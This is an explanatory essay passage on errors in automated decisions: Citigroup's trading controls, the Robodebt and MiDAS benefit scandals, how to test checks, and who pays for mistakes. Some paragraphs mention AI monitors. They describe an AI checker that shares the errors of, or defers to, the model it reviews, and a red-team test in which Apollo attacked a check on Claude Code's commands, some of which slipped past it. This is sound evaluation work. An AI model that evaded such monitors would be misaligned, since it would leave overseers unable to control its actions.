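The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. A major European share index briefly fell by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

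A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup didn't extend it to London until eleven days after the error. Such a limit can be useful without being precise. Four billion dollars is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell and less than a hundredth of what the trader entered. It would still let through a mistaken order for $3 billion, so firms also need lower limits on single orders.

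The blocks that did work also had a weakness, because they cancelled 58 orders as impossibly large but let the other 291 in the same basket continue. Finding that many absurd items in a batch is a good reason to hold the whole batch until a person has looked at it.

The people meant to monitor the trading did not stop it either. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the remaining alerts 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

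The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. The PRA's fine was the first it had imposed under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

Other firms also have gaps. In 2025 the FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that most understood their duties, but compliance varied significantly, with shortcomings in areas such as testing and governance (Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*). National regulators in the EU have also applied the rules differently, including those on pre-trade limits, so ESMA (2026), the EU's markets authority, issued non-binding guidance to make their approaches more consistent. Trading is the best available model for hard limits, but even there, having a rule does not ensure that firms set the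 right limits.

### Checks that share the system's mistakes

Two safeguards that rely on the same data can fail together, as they did at Citigroup when a data feed was missing. The trader's own check showed a harmless number. The warning about the basket's total value appeared, but only as a notice that the software could not find the value because market data were missing. The PRA notes that the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the 711 messages to read it.

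Reid and colleagues warn that an AI model used to check another AI model may make the same errors as the system it evaluates, or may agree with it too readily. Two models that learned from similar text, for example, may misread a rule in the same way.

Suppose the example agency installs a check that catches 80% of errors. If it catches every kind equally well, 4,000 of the 20,000 errors get through. But if 10,000 of the errors come from a misreading of the law that the programmers also built into the check, it misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 12,000 get through. A test that used only the other kinds of error would still show a detection rate of 80%.

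The agency can reduce this risk by basing the check on different information. If the check recalculates each benefit with the same rule for four-weekly pay, it will confirm every mistake. Looking instead for benefits that drop sharply while the claimant's yearly income stays the same would find many of these mistakes, even if the check's designers had never thought about pay dates.

People and software can also overlook the same things. Anthropic's testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands get past both.

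### Wrongful blocks and outdated limits

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still block many correct decisions, because there are so many of them. Suppose the agency's check also blocks 2% of correct decisions. In a year it blocks 16,000 errors and 19,600 correct decisions. If the agency improves its software until only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the check blocks 4,000 errors and 19,900 correct decisions. The share of justified blocks falls from 45% to 17%, although the check is no worse.

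The ten reviewers could examine all 35,600 blocked cases in the first example in just over half their working year. If the agency instead treated every block as a refusal, it would wrongly refuse thousands of people. Delays can also do harm, so the agency should review blocked payments before less urgent cases.

Frequent wrongful blocks also tempt people to loosen the controls. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. When the pandemic made share prices swing in March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. During the 2022 error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more, and Citigroup restored it four days after the error.

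The original change may have been reasonable, since a control that keeps stopping normal trades is of little use. The mistake was leaving an emergency setting in place after the emergency ended. A temporary change should have an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless someone justifies the new one. The organization should also record who changed a limit and who approved it. At Citigroup, traders made 985 changes to one limit in about a year without the required approval, according to the PRA.

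A benefits agency's limits can become outdated in the same way. Suppose the example agency normally cancels about 100 benefits a day and sets a hard limit of 150. If a faulty data match flags 5,000 benefits for cancellation in one day, the software stops after 150. But if the number of claimants grows by half, the agency will reach the limit on ordinary days, and its staff will get used to raising it. Hard limits are best at stopping large, sudden errors, so even an up-to-date limit wouldn't catch the rule for four-weekly pay, which causes only 200 errors a year, fewer than one a day.

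### How to test a check

An organization has to measure both what a check lets through and what it wrongly blocks. It can start with known errors, as it does when it tests reviewers, but the people who build the check should not see all of them. Anthropic and Apollo Research tested the Claude Code check this way. Apollo first shared a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the check, and then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. On the second set, the improved check stopped about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. An organization should therefore repeat its old tests after every change.

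Across both sets, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the check fails in ordinary use.

For that, an organization needs random samples of real decisions. If the check caught 80% of every kind of error, about 0.4% of the decisions it passes at the example agency would be wrong. To estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, reviewers would have to examine about 3,800 passed decisions, which would take 950 hours. If the check repeats the misreading of the law, the rate would be about 1.2%, and the sample would reveal the difference as long as the reviewers read the law correctly. A random sample of 400 blocked decisions would be enough to estimate the share that were wrongly blocked to within about five percentage points.

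The process also needs testing from beginning to end. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one by one and never following an order through all of them. The example agency could run a claim with an income a thousand times too high through a copy of its full system and see where the claim stops. It could then cut off a data source and try again. If the check can't calculate a payment because data are missing, it should hold the case for a person instead of showing a warning that staff can dismiss.

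## Correcting every affected decision and assigning the cost

An agency can learn from an audit how many people it has wronged without learning who they are. If the example agency's auditor reviews 3,012 decisions and finds 60 errors, the agency can correct those 60, but about 19,940 other people will still have a wrong decision, and most of them will never appeal.

To reach them, the agency needs a look-back correction, which can start with sorting the 60 errors by cause. If 30 of them come from one rule, that rule probably caused about 10,000 of the year's errors. A rule that causes only 200 errors a year has about a 55% chance of causing none of the errors in the sample, so the agency should sort its appeals by cause too.

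Once the agency knows the cause, it has six things to do:

1. Stop the faulty rule, and stop collecting any money that depends on its results.
2. Trace the rule through the decision logs to find out when it ran.
3. Identify everyone it affected, including people who have since left the system.
4. Reverse the decisions or make them again.
5. Pay what it owes without waiting for people to claim.
6. Publish how many people the fault affected, how many it has repaid and how many it still has to reach.

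Suppose the fault is in the rule for four-weekly pay. If the log records how often each claimant is paid, the agency can pull out the 10,000 relevant decisions, recalculate them by computer and find the 200 that change. If it doesn't, staff have to look through a million files. At one minute per file, that would take ten reviewers more than a year.

The agency therefore has to record, from the start, the facts behind each decision, their sources, the version of the rule that applied, and any money it later paid or collected as a result. It also needs up-to-date contact and bank details. By February 2026, Services Australia had repaid only 338 of the nearly 44,000 people who had paid it too much, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds*.

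### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used a system known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software spread the income in those figures evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would correctly report no income for the next 13 fortnights. The software could count $500 of income in each of those fortnights and issue a demand for repayment.

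Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 high-risk cases a year by hand and used averages only as a last resort, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021). Under Robodebt, people had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and the software used the average if they didn't.

The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a class action settlement.

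Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the system started, that averaging might not comply with the law. By the end of May 2017, an appeals tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The Federal Court of Australia found that the government could have avoided much of the harm by following these decisions or by appealing them so a court could settle the question. Instead, the government kept the system running for another two and a half years.

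When the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop relying on averages alone, Services Australia's records had no field showing which debts depended on them. The agency assigned 750 staff to find out by hand, according to the Muswellbrook Chronicle's *No clarity on how many owed back robo debt*. They began with people whose recorded earnings were identical every fortnight, a likely sign of averaging. The agency later added more than 97,000 debts by widening the search to those that predated the online system and others it had missed. By August 2020 it had found 525,648 averaged debts, about 70% of all the debts the programme had raised.

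The agency kept collecting each debt until staff had classified it as averaged. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it could not easily pause these debts alone, because its system spread each repayment across everything a person owed. The Ombudsman thought it should have paused all the programme's debts, since briefly delaying collection of a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an invalid one.

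In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts. It cancelled these debts instead of recalculating them, so it probably also refunded some people it really had overpaid. That was a reasonable trade-off for speed. Current claimants received refunds automatically, while former claimants had to supply their bank details first. By November 2020 the agency had dealt with most people's debts.

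In June 2020 the agency estimated that it might miss between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, but the Ombudsman could not tell how it got that range. A random sample would have given a clearer answer. If an independent reviewer had checked 300 random debts from the roughly 225,000 that staff had classified as unaffected, and found no mistakes, the number missed would probably have been below about 2,250.

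Compensation took much longer than the refunds. The 2021 settlement added $112 million, mainly for the time people had gone without their money. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later uncovered new evidence. In June 2026, a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The government planned to pay them by the end of the year (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

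The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the ignored warnings. It said Services Australia should bring tribunal cases that raise important legal questions to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor should publish significant first-instance decisions on social security. It also said the government should consider having a body that could audit automated decisions, and should let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

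### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS, which accused people of benefit fraud. Fraud findings jumped immediately, according to Boing Boing (2016). The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the software's findings, and that it had automatically imposed large fines on the people accused (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*).

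The software had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people by August 2015, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A state review in February 2016 put its error rate at 92%, because only 8% of appeals had ended in a finding of fraud. Appeals are not a reliable way to estimate the overall error rate, but the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a similar figure of 93%. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

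This fault would have been easy to find by checking a few accusations. If 93% of accusations are false, the chance that three chosen at random are all correct is 0.07^3, or about 0.03%. The jump in fraud findings should have prompted someone to check at least three.

Claimants sued in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Some people the state had wrongly accused did not qualify for a payment, according to Michigan Public (2022).

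| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Early warnings | Legal advice in 2014, then about 29 tribunal decisions by May 2017 | The jump in fraud findings, then a lawsuit in 2015 |
| Final approval of compensation | June 2021 and June 2026 | January 2024 |
| Time from first wrongful decisions to last approval | Almost 11 years | Just over 10 years |
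| What could have exposed the fault sooner | An outside lawyer's review of the tribunal decisions | A check of a few random accusations |

Random checks would have been less reliable in Australia, where reviewers might have shared the software's mistake about the law.

### When tracing everyone costs too much

Australia also has a much older fault that it may never be able to trace completely. From at least the early 1990s, officials often spread the income on a payslip evenly across two benefit periods when the payslip covered parts of both. The law generally did not allow this. According to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), the practice may have affected 5.5 million debts belonging to about 3 million people.

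Services Australia examined 970 of these debts and found that the practice had affected 63%. It could recalculate 409 of them, of which 272 went down, 126 went up and 11 stayed the same. The median change was less than $100. Some paper files took 12 weeks to arrive from the archives, and in 20 cases the agency found no records there, according to a document on Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website.

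Recalculating even a simple debt takes about 7.5 hours. If the practice affected 63% of the 5.5 million debts and all of those were simple, recalculating them would take more than 16,000 people a full year. The Department of Social Services argued that moving so many experts to old debts would delay payments to people who need help now. It also objected to cancelling every debt, because more than 90% of the affected debts would still exist after a correct calculation.

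One option it considered was to make the old method lawful retrospectively and offer compensation to people who applied within a year, based on the size of the debt and without any recalculation. This would be much quicker, and for errors this small, an approximate payment is better than waiting decades for an exact one. But anyone who did not apply would get nothing, and the department acknowledged that people who struggle to deal with government might not apply. An agency that has someone's current bank details could pay a standard amount automatically and require applications only from people it can't find.

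### Why errors can be cheap for the operator

Suppose each of the example agency's 20,000 errors costs a claimant $500, for a total of $10 million. If claimants contest 5% of the errors and the agency repays those in full, it pays $500,000 and claimants lose the other $9.5 million.

Spending $1 million to fix the software would clearly be worthwhile for the public, but an agency that looked only at its own budget would save $500,000 by leaving the fault alone. The incentive is even worse if the operator keeps the money it wrongly collects. In Michigan, false accusations generated millions of dollars in fines, which went into a fund the legislature used to help balance the state budget, according to Boing Boing.

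### Making the operator pay for the whole harm

A collective action lets many people bring one claim. The first Robodebt settlement came to about $284 for each of the 394,000 people entitled to a share, before legal costs. Hardly anyone would sue alone for that amount. The approved legal costs up to that point were $8.4 million, or about $21 per person. Collective complaints can also prompt a regulator to act, as the drivers' complaint against Uber did.

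But somebody has to take the risk of bringing the case. The law firm behind the Robodebt action worked without a guaranteed fee and promised to cover the claimants' costs if they lost. The judge thought the case would probably not have been possible otherwise.

Another solution is to increase the penalty to make up for the people who never complain. The legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay for it. At the example agency, each of the 1,000 successful claimants would receive $500 / 0.05, or $10,000, so the agency would pay the full $10 million. A regulator could charge the agency the same amount by basing a fine on all the affected decisions, which would avoid giving a few claimants a windfall. The other 19,000 cases would still need a look-back correction.

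Strict liability makes an operator pay for harm whether or not it was careless. This could matter in cases like Robodebt, where the judge doubted that the claimants could prove negligence. The judge thought they had a much better case for recovering money that the government had no right to keep, but that kind of claim doesn't compensate someone for years of distress.

Legislators could also put the burden of proof on the operator, which holds the records. Once a claimant showed that a faulty rule had applied to their case, the operator would have to prove that the decision was still right. Missing records would count against the operator that failed to keep them. This burden of proof needs a time limit, because the Australian debts that may have involved the old payslip method are 19 years old on average.

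### Objections to heavier liability

Heavy liability can discourage the use of good software if it applies only to software. Suppose staff at the example agency would get 4% of decisions wrong, twice the software's error rate. Their errors would cause $20 million of harm, but if claimants contested 5% of them and the agency paid only for those, it would pay $1 million. If it had to pay for every software error, it would pay $10 million, so it could save $9 million by going back to staff decisions, even though they are less accurate. The same liability should therefore apply to staff and software decisions.

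Multiplied damages can also exceed the harm. If publicity raised the share of errors that people contest from 5% to 20%, awards of $10,000 each would cost the agency $40 million for $10 million of harm. A fine based on a sample audit would avoid this problem, but it might discourage operators from looking for their own errors. A law could make this less likely by fining operators only for errors that remain uncorrected after a deadline. An agency that found and corrected 90% of its 20,000 errors in time would then pay for 2,000.

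Service may also become slower. If fear of liability led the example agency to hold an extra 5% of its decisions for a 15-minute review, it would need about eight more reviewers to keep claimants from waiting longer.

Fines against public agencies are poorly targeted because taxpayers pay them. Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News, but the people who ran the system did not pay that money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore also recommended letting the public service commissioner investigate the conduct of former agency heads.

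### Vendors and deployers

When an organization (the deployer) buys its software from a vendor, each can blame the other for errors. If the example agency had bought its benefits software, the vendor might say that the agency chose the wrong setting for four-weekly pay, and the agency might reply that the vendor never explained the setting. Claimants can't tell who is right, and they shouldn't have to wait for a correction until the dispute is settled.

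The GDPR has a good way of assigning the cost of unlawful uses of personal data. If a company and its supplier are both responsible for the same harm, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then recover the other's share. Each can escape liability only by proving that it was not responsible in any way.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software manufacturers strictly liable for defective products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid benefit. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

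In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether rejected job applicants can sue the vendor of the software employers used. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

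A collective claim against a vendor can address a fault that affects hundreds of employers, even if none of them has noticed it. But the vendor may not know whom each employer rejected, or why. Organizations that use the software should therefore have to compensate the people affected first and settle with the vendor afterwards. Their contracts should require the vendor to keep old versions of the software, report any fault to every customer and help trace the decisions it affected.
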